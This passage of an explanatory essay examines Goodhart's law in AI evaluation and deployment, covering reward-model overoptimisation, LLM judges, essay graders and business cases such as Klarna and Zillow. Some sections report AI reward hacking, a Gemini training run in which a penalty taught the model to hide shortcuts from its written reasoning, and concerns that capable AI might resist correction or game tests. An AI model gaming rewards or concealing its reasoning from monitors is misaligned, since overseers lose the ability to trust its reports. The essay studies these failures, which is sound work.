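| Correlation between measure and goal | Smallest share it is safe to select |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.99995 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.9 would please most people who test automated systems, yet by this rule they could safely discard only about half of the options. (It is a correlation between scores, which is not the same as an agreement rate of 90%.)

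The rule is rough. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, average quality peaks at almost 97 when someone keeps the top 3.5%, a quarter of the share the rule recommends. The rule also assumes that the goal has a limited range, as quality does here. If some options are extraordinarily good, a very high score is more likely to reflect real quality. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws, harm starts only at about the top one in 4 million, whereas the rule puts it at one in 256. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

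### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

The assumption of independence is often wrong. For example, a program that copies one hospital's preferences will make its largest errors on the patients that hospital treats badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and look at two cases.

When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, dependence between them changes how much the goal rises with the measure, but the goal still rises. Suppose the goal's standard deviation is twice the discrepancy's. If the two are independent, each extra point on the measure brings 0.8 points of the goal on average. With a correlation of 0.4, the gain falls to about 0.73, because more of a high score comes from the discrepancy, and with a correlation of −0.4 it rises to about 0.94. Majka and El-Mhamdi call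 such cases benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure fades among the top options.

In their other case, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, the goal is usually low and can't fall below zero, and the worst options have the largest discrepancies. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong". By their definitions, the heavy-tailed answers in the table above are only a weak case, because average quality falls back towards 50, not 0.

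Surprisingly, they also found that the goal can fall faster when the tail of the discrepancy is lighter. In their example, doubling the score required for selection eventually cuts the average goal to a quarter with one tail and to a sixteenth with a lighter one. Large discrepancies are rarer with the lighter tail, but the options that have them are worse. The damage therefore depends on which options have the large discrepancies as well as on how heavy the tail is.

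Such a link between goal and discrepancy can arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to one user. Both the measure and the goal estimated the user's satisfaction, but the measure understated how much past recommendations would shift the user's tastes, while the goal used the correct figure. The two correlated at 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539 on the goal. This is a toy example, and they do not offer it as compelling evidence, but a test on past data would have missed the problem.

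### Reward models

Developers optimise language models heavily for agreement with people. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may match people well on ordinary answers, but the language model can produce answers unlike any that people have rated.

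Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known experiment on this in 2022. According to *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), the true reward rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the reward model's score kept improving. This matches the heavy-tailed column above. But the "true" reward was the score of another model, which stood in for human raters. The experiment therefore shows how two models' scores diverge when one is optimised, and it doesn't measure how much worse people would have found the answers. The language models are also long out of date, so the point at which their reward peaked is no guide to current ones.

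Sahoo and Shenk looked at legal questions whose answers they could check. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, which make text look like a lawyer's, but no reward for correctness. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

The fall came mostly from missing answers rather than a loss of legal ability. Before training, the model gave an answer in the required format 90% of the time, and afterwards only 10.9%. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, though this rests on only about 35 answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that. Its responses grew until they reached the limit, and the answer, which had to come last, was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model also learned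 to avoid committing to an answer, which a longer limit would reveal.

This is a weaker example of Goodhart's law than it seems, because the reward had almost no correlation with correctness during training and so was hardly a good measure in the first place. It does show how easily a model can learn to look expert. Every case name extracted from the trained model's responses to one set of test questions had a plausible form, so only a search in a database of real cases could have exposed the invented ones.

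### Essay graders and LLM judges

Automated essay grading is an older example of a measure that worked until someone tried to game it. In the early 2010s, commercial programs gave marks that matched human graders' about as well as the graders' marks matched each other. Then Les Perelman, who had run a writing programme at MIT, built the BABEL generator with a group of students. It turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words, and some of the commercial programs gave it high marks.

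Both findings can be true. Developers had trained and tested the graders on essays by students who were trying to make sense. In those essays, length, rare words and complicated sentences tend to accompany good writing, so a program could match human graders by measuring them. Nothing in the test separated the look of a good essay from its content, but the generator's gibberish did. Few students would hand in gibberish, so this doesn't show that many were getting marks they hadn't earned. But the high agreement rate gave no protection against anyone who wrote to score well with the program, and schools that use such graders give their students a reason to do so.

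LLM judges have similar weaknesses. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, note that these judges tend to favour long answers, fluent answers and answers they wrote themselves. If an agent's task is to book a flight, for example, a judge may pass it for writing a polished confirmation even though the booking failed.

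Developers often respond by using several judges and treating disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric (the written marking criteria) is unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether fixing the rubric helps. Five judges from three companies applied the criteria one at a time. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most often and, for comparison, an equal number of others chosen at random.

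On a collection of news summaries, the rewriting increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects agreement for chance but can handle more than two graders, rose from about 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting random criteria had little effect on it. But the judges came no closer to the human experts; their rank correlation changed by −0.007 (plausible range −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by as much as Han and Kim had required in advance.

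A developer who looked only at agreement among the judges would have concluded that the new rubric was better. Any loss of agreement with people was too small to detect, so the study doesn't show that the rubric was worse. In the model's terms, the whole gain in agreement among the judges came from the discrepancy. A clearer rule helps judges apply it in the same way, but that can still differ from how people would apply it.

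Quinn and colleagues had more success by tuning a rubric against a firmer standard, whether the task had actually succeeded. Their judge graded attempts at customer-service tasks, and a program tried different wordings of the rubric and favoured those whose verdicts best matched the outcomes. On new tasks, the judge's overall agreement with the outcomes was not significantly better than that of a judge with a standard rubric. However, it passed 11.5% of the failed attempts, compared with 17.3% under the standard rubric. They consider this figure more important because passing a failure means releasing a broken agent, while failing a success only means another try.

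They describe the improvement as passing failures "roughly half as often", but the drop is only a third, and it comes from just three cases. Still, the improvement illustrates that optimising a measure need not spoil it. They optimised agreement with real outcomes, tried only a limited number of wordings, and checked the result on tasks they had not used for tuning.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

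A recent accident at Google is more direct evidence that putting pressure on a measure can make it worse. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether the model is taking shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task. The written reasoning is a proxy for what the model is really doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

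Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with their typical features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it did mention fell from about 89 to about 80, so someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that a careful reader could have caught from the reasoning alone fell from nearly nine in ten to less than two in three.

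Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. The mentions stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline. It was a small run that was not part of any released model, and the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. The mechanism is the causal one, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the mention just as well as by leaving out the shortcut, and leaving out the mention is often easier. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

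### Managers who take the measure for the goal

The problems so far come from systems or suppliers that find ways to score well, but the people who read the scores can also make mistakes. Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for when managers lose sight of the goal behind a measure and treat the measure as the goal. For instance, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to think of survey scores as satisfaction itself.

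Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term "surrogation" in 2012, found that managers tend to choose whatever raises a measure even when it works against the company's strategy. Paying managers by the measure strengthened this tendency, but it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when managers lost money by it, so greed doesn't fully explain it. In a later study by Tayler and others, managers showed the same tendency when they were simply shown a measure and told that it mattered no more than any other.

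Wells Fargo, an American bank, is the standard example of the damage done when a measure becomes a target. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked how many products each customer held. Managers began to pursue that number for its own sake, and employees opened accounts that customers had never asked for.

The same could easily happen with agreement rates. An administrator who receives a monthly figure for how often the hospital's diagnostic program matches its doctors may start to call the figure "accuracy" and then see no reason to check accuracy separately. This can happen even if no one optimises the program, and it makes the other failures more harmful because the people who should notice that the measure no longer tracks the goal have stopped looking at the goal.

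In experiments, managers confuse the measure with the strategy less when their pay depends on several measures and when they helped to choose the strategy. A hospital could report agreement alongside missed diagnoses and doctors' hours, so that no single figure can easily stand for all of them. However, a field study of 27 managers suggests that surrogation can help at lower levels of an organisation. Executives in the study had designed their dashboards to make the staff below them treat the measures as the strategy. If the measure is good and the job is narrow, a person who pursues the measure may do the job well.

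### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Goodhart's law is easy to overstate. Schools, companies and AI developers all optimise proxies and often get more of what they want. Even in the 2022 experiment on reward models, the true reward rose before it fell, so a developer who refused to optimise the imperfect reward would have avoided the fall but also missed the earlier gain.

Two old video games show that whether a proxy fails as a target depends heavily on what the system is able to do. When OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, it learned to circle in one spot, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly while crashing into things, and it never finished the race. Programs trained to score points in Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, became very good at the game. The score was an imperfect proxy for playing well in both games, but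 Breakout offers no way to score highly while playing badly.

Agreement with real people on a fixed set of cases is more like Breakout than critics of agreement metrics tend to admit. An agreement rate can't exceed 100%, and a program that matches the specialists in every case is as accurate on those cases as they are. By maximizing agreement on those cases, a hospital can lose at most the chance to do better than its specialists.

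That protection disappears when the set of cases is no longer fixed or the judgements no longer come from real people. A supplier that can choose which cases count may reach 100% agreement by avoiding the hard ones. A reward model's score has no such ceiling, because it covers whatever a language model can write, including answers no person has ever judged. An essay grader that is safe with the essays students used to write is unsafe with the ones they might learn to write. Each of these situations allows a very large discrepancy, which the heavy tail in the model represents.

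The amount of selection also matters. A hospital that chooses one of five programs keeps the top 20%, and in the example with a correlation of 0.99, the heavy tail does no damage at that level. Training a language model against a reward model in effect searches through vastly more options. One way to limit the risk is to optimise less, by keeping the top few per cent by score and choosing among them at random. This gives up some of the benefit when the measure is good, but it avoids seeking out the options with the most extreme discrepancies.

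The tables above cannot show how much optimisation is safe, because that depends on how the discrepancy behaves in cases that have not yet occurred. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, that a harmful one is plausibly the default, and that optimisation of general-purpose AI systems should therefore be limited. The first claim seems right, because both columns of the table of answers had the same correlation on ordinary cases and the same average quality in the top 10%.

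But developers who don't know the breaking point in advance can still measure the goal on a sample as they go, and return to an earlier version when results start to get worse. Sahoo and Shenk recorded correct answers throughout their training run, which would have shown anyone watching that the rising reward was not producing more of them. This works only if someone can still measure the goal and undo the mistake. Maier and colleagues expect very capable AI systems to resist correction, and a model that recognises when people are testing it could make the sample results look better than they should. A hospital with a diagnostic program is in an easier position because it can follow up some patients and switch the program off.

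## The case that benefits depend on use, and the evidence on profit

Even when optimisation hasn't spoiled a measure, a machine that scores well on it can bring little benefit. Suppose a program reads scans as well as a good radiologist and keeps doing so with new patients, and nobody games the comparison. The hospital still gains little if a radiologist must read every scan anyway, or if patients then wait just as long for a biopsy. Many economists expect this to be common. They argue that a machine's value depends on how people reorganise their work around it, which step then becomes the bottleneck, and what the machine replaces.

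Profit is a convenient goal for testing this view because companies already keep accounts. But accounts rarely show what would have happened without the machine, and a company can earn a lot by selling AI that does little for its customers.

### What a correct prediction is worth

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into two parts. Prediction is estimating what is the case, and judgement, in their sense, is working out how good or bad each possible result would be. A bank deciding whether to approve a card payment needs both. If refusing a genuine payment costs it $5 and approving a fraudulent one costs $100, it should refuse any payment with more than a 4.8% chance of being fraudulent (5 ÷ 105). If refusing a genuine payment costs $20 instead, the threshold rises to 16.7% (20 ÷ 120).

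A program that perfectly matches the bank's fraud analysts also copies their threshold. If the analysts have been turning away too many honest customers, the bank will keep losing that business, though it will spend less on reviews. Agrawal and his co-authors assume that only people can judge how much each kind of mistake costs, which was a safer assumption in 2019 than it is now. Whether people or machines do it, the bank still has to estimate those costs, and an agreement rate doesn't provide them.

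### The productivity J-curve

Companies also have to change how they work, which costs money before it earns any. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) discusses these complementary investments, such as new processes, training and managers' experience. Electricity is one of its examples. Factories took about a generation to benefit fully from it because owners had to rethink their buildings' layout.

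Such investments at first make productivity look lower than it is, and later make it look higher. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and for two years ten of the workers redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to $9 million a year with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten workers are building something of value that the statistics leave out. When they return to their usual jobs, output rises to $11 million. The whole gain then counts as greater efficiency in the statistics, although part of it is the return on two years of uncounted work. A graph of the error over time dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

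Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2017 American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures, mostly because of investments that accompanied software and computers. The effect of AI was then "small but growing". They estimate these hidden investments from stock prices. If a company's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they treat the difference as an uncounted asset. This works only if investors value companies about right. During a bubble, they would count some of the investors' enthusiasm as useful reorganisation.

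People can also use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointment, since failing and promising projects look alike near the bottom of the curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that slow growth could instead mean the technology is less useful than people hope. A company can get some idea of which explanation applies by checking whether it is redesigning anything. If it has bought a program but left everyone's job unchanged, it has little reason to expect later gains.

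### So-so automation

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), describe a worse possibility, in which the benefits never come. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also cuts costs, which lets companies lower prices, expand and hire people for other work. What they call "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout tills and automated customer service, take away many tasks but cut costs too little to lead to much hiring.

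Suppose a company pays $20 for a person to handle a customer's call. A machine that does it for $19 saves 5%, and one that does it for $2 saves 90%. Both displace the same worker, and both could have the same agreement rate with that worker, so you can't use the rate to tell a so-so technology from a very good one.

If a machine agrees perfectly with the person it replaces, the company can save at most the $20 a call that the person cost, minus the cost of running and checking the machine. To gain more, the company has to do something it didn't do before, such as answering calls at night or handling enquiries that weren't worth $20.

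### Whether copying people is the right aim

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argues that developers and managers too often try to make machines copy people. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including pottery, herding and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still only clay pots, carts and bad medicine. Most of the value economies have added since then came from new goods and services. He also imagines Jeff Bezos putting robot cashiers in existing bookshops. That might have cut costs a little, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

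Copying whole jobs is also difficult. A program may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but Brynjolfsson counts 26 other tasks in the job, such as comforting patients. He and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates current language models, so AI must be able to do more of the tasks now.

He also explains why managers choose substitution anyway. They can swap a machine into one existing task without redesigning the business, and they can easily compare performance before and after. Agreement metrics probably add to this temptation because they can only test a machine on work that people already do, so nobody could have usefully measured Amazon's agreement with a bookshop cashier.

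The Daedalus argument has a gap, however, because its list of automated jobs leaves out invention. If Daedalus's machines had also matched the best Greek inventors, and he could have built thousands of them, the Greeks might have had modern medicine much sooner. Brynjolfsson's conclusion holds for machines that copy routine work, but a cheap copy of a researcher could produce the new goods and services he values. His other worry would remain, because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and even a very productive economy might leave many of them worse off.

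Older machines rarely copied people's methods. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, points out that someone toasting bread over a fire must keep watching and adjusting it, while a toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source. A self-cleaning oven burns off dirt at high heat, without identifying it or planning how to remove it as a person would. A rabbit-shaped mould lets someone make chocolate rabbits without a carver's knowledge of what rabbits look like.

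These machines do match people's results in a narrow range of conditions. Grace's point is therefore an objection to assuming that a good machine must reason or behave like an expert, not to comparing outputs. She suggests that people use flexible intelligence for rare problems and build an inflexible tool once a problem is common enough to justify the cost. Language models may change that calculation by making flexible intelligence cheap. A company with a million identical invoices might still do better with a standard form than with a program that reads each invoice as a clerk would.

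### R1/XCON: a program that paid its way

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had an early success with an expert system. Its VAX computers typically had about 90 components, and staff had to check that each order was complete and work out where everything went. In 1978 the company and Carnegie Mellon University began building the system, R1, to do this. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that the later version, XCON, configured more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 machines.

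XCON was faster than the staff had been and made fewer mistakes. This saved money because customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed payment. The program also arranged components more consistently than people did, and the company used that consistency to fine-tune its factory, a benefit nobody had planned. The technical editors, who had done the configuring, moved on to harder problems.

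The early years looked much like the bottom of a J-curve. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and kept making mistakes, and the company nearly cancelled the project three times because people had expected an instant expert. Developers eventually spent more than 50 person-years on the program and expanded it to about 3,500 rules. About half of the added rules dealt with new types of computer or new duties such as laying out cables, and the rest corrected or refined what the program already did. Upkeep remained expensive. Bobrow and his co-authors considered it "very worthwhile", but they give no figures for the costs or savings.

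XCON's success measure was also much closer to the goal than an agreement rate is. An assembled computer either has all its parts in workable places or it doesn't, and the company quickly finds out if a part is missing. A specific person was responsible for each kind of error, from wrong part descriptions to gaps in the rules.

### Zillow: accurate estimates and bad purchases

Zillow, an American property website, publishes automated estimates of what homes are worth. By 2021 it put the median error at about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for others. In 2018 it had also started using pricing software to buy homes, aiming to resell them within months. It announced in November 2021 that it would close that business, after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter.

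A buyer can lose money this way even if its estimates are right on average, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5%, which implies a median error of about 3.4%. Zillow offers what it thinks each home is worth, and owners know the true value and sell only if the offer exceeds it. Half of the offers are too high, and those are the ones that owners accept. The average error among them is:

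5% × √(2/π) ≈ 4%

Zillow would therefore overpay by about 4% on the homes it buys, although its average error over all homes is zero. This is like the regressional form of Goodhart's law, except that the sellers do the selecting. The loss depends on what owners know and want:

| Zillow's offer | Owners | Share who sell | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimate | Know the true value | 50% | 4.0% too high |
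| Its estimate | Make independent errors of 5% themselves | 50% | 2.8% too high |
| 5% below its estimate | Know the true value | 16% | 2.6% too high |
| 5% below its estimate | Know the true value, but take up to 5% less for a quick sale | 50% | 1.0% too low |

The company buys below value only in the last case, and it gets a margin of 1% instead of the 5% it might have expected. It would still have to pay for repairs, interest and selling. With errors of 2% instead of 5%, the margin would be 3.4%, so accuracy matters, but the company would have to measure it on the homes it bought.

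Selection was probably only part of Zillow's trouble. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead, and an error in the forecast for a whole city affects every home Zillow buys there. The published estimates remained useful for Zillow's original business, where they attract visitors whom agents pay to reach. An estimate that is 5% too high does little harm on a web page, but Zillow overpays if it buys the home at that price.

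### Klarna's customer-service assistant

The Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer-service assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, in early 2024. Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (announcement reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). The company also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million profit improvement.

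The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence of behavioural equivalence than they seem, because a test of equivalence has to give the assistant and the human agents the same inputs. The assistant handles two-thirds of the chats and probably gets most of the easy ones, while people get the disputes and confusing cases. If its questions are easier, equal scores could mean that it gives worse service. The drop in repeat enquiries is more encouraging, though it could partly reflect customers who gave up.

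In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told reporters that the company had focused too much on cutting customer service costs and that "what you end up having is lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reported that the company was recruiting people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a human.

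Klarna never withdrew the assistant, although many reports treated this news as the end of the experiment. Siemiatkowski later said the headlines were wrong. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, he said the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. He said the new recruits were for more demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

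These comparisons with human staff are hard to check. In 2024 Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations with 700 agents, or about 3,300 each per month. The 2025 figures work out at about 1,600 errands per person. At the 2024 rate, 2025's 1.3 million errands would be the work of only about 400 people. The assistant may have taken on harder problems by 2025, or one errand may involve several conversations. But Klarna's rising count of "equivalent agents" doesn't by itself show that it was saving more labour.

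By the third quarter of 2025 Klarna put the figure at 853 agents and the savings at $60 million. Customer Experience Dive (2025) noted that customer service and operations had cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The savings claim could still be right, because the number of active users had grown by 32% and the cost per user had fallen by about 10%. But the assistant was already running in the earlier quarter, so that fall doesn't show what Klarna saved by introducing it. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the same outlet that customers had complained of generic answers, and that Klarna had laid off people with valuable knowledge of the company.

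The company as a whole has become more efficient. Klarna (2026) reported that since late 2022 its revenue had risen by 104% while operating expenses had fallen by 8% and headcount by 49%, and credited much of this to AI. The assistant can explain only part of the improvement. Klarna outsourced some of its customer service, and outsourced agents don't count towards headcount. The company was also selling more loans and banking services, which raises revenue per employee whether people or AI answer the chats.

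For 2025 Klarna reported revenue of $3.5 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $65 million, but made a loss after all costs. If the $60 million is an annual saving, it is under 2% of revenue but nearly as large as that adjusted profit. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 12% to $1.01 billion and the loss shrank, though profits fell short of expectations, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026). The assistant has probably saved Klarna money. Whether the saving justified the lower quality that Siemiatkowski described depends on how many customers left or spent less as a result, which Klarna's published figures don't isolate.

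### Code that passes tests and code that people use

Developers can test AI-written code by running it to see whether it works, without relying on an expert's opinion. But the people who maintain a software project can reject code that passes the tests because it is hard to read, breaks something the tests don't cover or doesn't follow the project's conventions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback.

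The difference matters for profit because somebody has to review the code. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to write a change and 15 minutes to check one written by AI. If half of the AI's changes are good enough and the engineer writes the rest by hand, the average time is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, which saves 25%. If checking takes 30 minutes instead, the saving disappears. If 80% of the changes are good enough and checking takes 15 minutes, the average falls to 27 minutes and the saving rises to 55%. A company that knows only the share of changes that pass the tests can't tell which of these situations it is in.

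Developers of AI tools have begun to measure whether people would use the output. The coding company Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them, or accept them into the project. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The score depends on which tasks Cognition chose, so it doesn't mean that companies would throw away half of their AI-written code. A merged change can still turn out to be useless, but a merge decision is better evidence of usefulness than a test result.

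### Do developers work faster?

METR tested speed more directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

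The result applies to experts working on familiar code, for whom AI had to improve on years of experience. Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied more ordinary conditions in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks developers completed by 26%. The plausible range runs from about 6% to 46%, and a developer can also complete more "tasks" by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

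METR's later data suggest a speed-up even for experienced developers. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit. Many developers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work where AI helped most. The tools have improved a great deal since, and the 2025 result no longer indicates what they can do.

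The first trial is still a useful warning about self-reports. The developers had just done the work, yet they were wrong about the direction of the effect, not just its size. A company's staff could make the same mistake when asked how much time AI saves them.

### Saved hours and the next bottleneck

Even a real saving of time on one step may do little for the whole project. If a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, then:

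overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a project. Doing it twice as fast makes the project 1.25 times as fast, and doing it instantly makes it only 1.67 times as fast. The remaining 60% might be meetings, testing or waiting for a customer to decide. People can sometimes reorganise those steps too, but that takes complementary investment beyond buying a better code-writing program.

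For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. The team concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

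Saved time can be useful even if the backlog grows. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and its scientists go from having ten ideas a month to fifteen, it still runs ten tests and the backlog grows by five each month. The laboratory benefits only if the scientists can pick out the better ideas, or if they spend the saved hours on testing. The survey can't show how often either happens, and the seven hours are the scientists' own estimate.

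Google DeepMind is a more striking case because its business is AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's better-than-expected score to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

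This fits the bottleneck argument well, since experiments on large models need scarce computing power however quickly someone writes the code. But AI may still have made a difference. If the easy improvements are running out, progress might have slowed without it instead of staying steady. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant newer models than those in the October report, or a contribution too small to change the trend. The October report is stronger evidence because it compared progress over time, but it may already be out of date.

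### Who makes the money

The strongest evidence against the pessimists is how much customers pay for AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The chipmaker Nvidia earns even more from AI. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that its net income was $65.3 billion in a single quarter.

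Those figures mainly describe sellers. Revenue isn't profit, since companies that develop AI spend heavily on computing power, and it is an expense for their customers. Still, customers can usually stop paying within months, and spending on this scale is hard to explain if most of them get nothing for it. Watson for Oncology shows that some customers will buy a product for its marketing value, but IBM never had sales on this scale, and it eventually sold Watson Health.

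Evidence from the buyers is more mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents decided what to send, and they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. This large productivity gain need not raise profit much. It cuts the labour cost of each issue by about 13%, so a company that spends 5.5% of its revenue on customer service, as Klarna did in late 2025, would save at most 0.7% of revenue, before paying for the software.

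Managers report many disappointments with AI. An IBM survey found that only about one AI project in four delivered the promised return, according to Fortune (2025). A project can miss its target and still make money, so this figure partly reflects how optimistic the targets were. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) describes a survey of 600 human-resources staff by Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Of those surveyed, 54.6% said that AI-related layoffs had not been worthwhile because the AI needed more supervision than expected. Careerminds has an interest in the subject and asked only people who had been involved in layoffs. The same article reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts when calls to its human staff increased after it introduced an AI system for customer service.

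A buyer's profits can also understate the benefit. Suppose AI cuts a law firm's cost of drafting a contract from $1,000 to $600. The first firm in a city to use it earns an extra $400 per contract, but once its rivals use it too, competition may push prices down by almost as much. The firms would then earn about what they did before, and their clients would keep most of the saving.

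## Does expert-level output spread knowledge?

A company can check its accounts to see whether a machine has paid off. Nobody keeps accounts of knowledge, so people who hope that AI will spread expertise often point to how well the machine performs on its own. That hope combines three separate claims:

1. People with no expert nearby can get answers as good as an expert's.
2. They understand those answers and act on them correctly.
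3. Human skill holds steady or grows, so that there are still people who can teach others and check the machine.

Agreement rates and exam scores are evidence only about whether good answers are available. A chatbot could pass every medical exam while its users leave out symptoms, ignore good advice or forget how to manage without it. IBM's case for using Watson for Oncology in hospitals without specialists relied mostly on tests of the program's answers.

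### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether good answers reach the people who ask for them. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. The ten scenarios included one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

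The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group relied on whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases.

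| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
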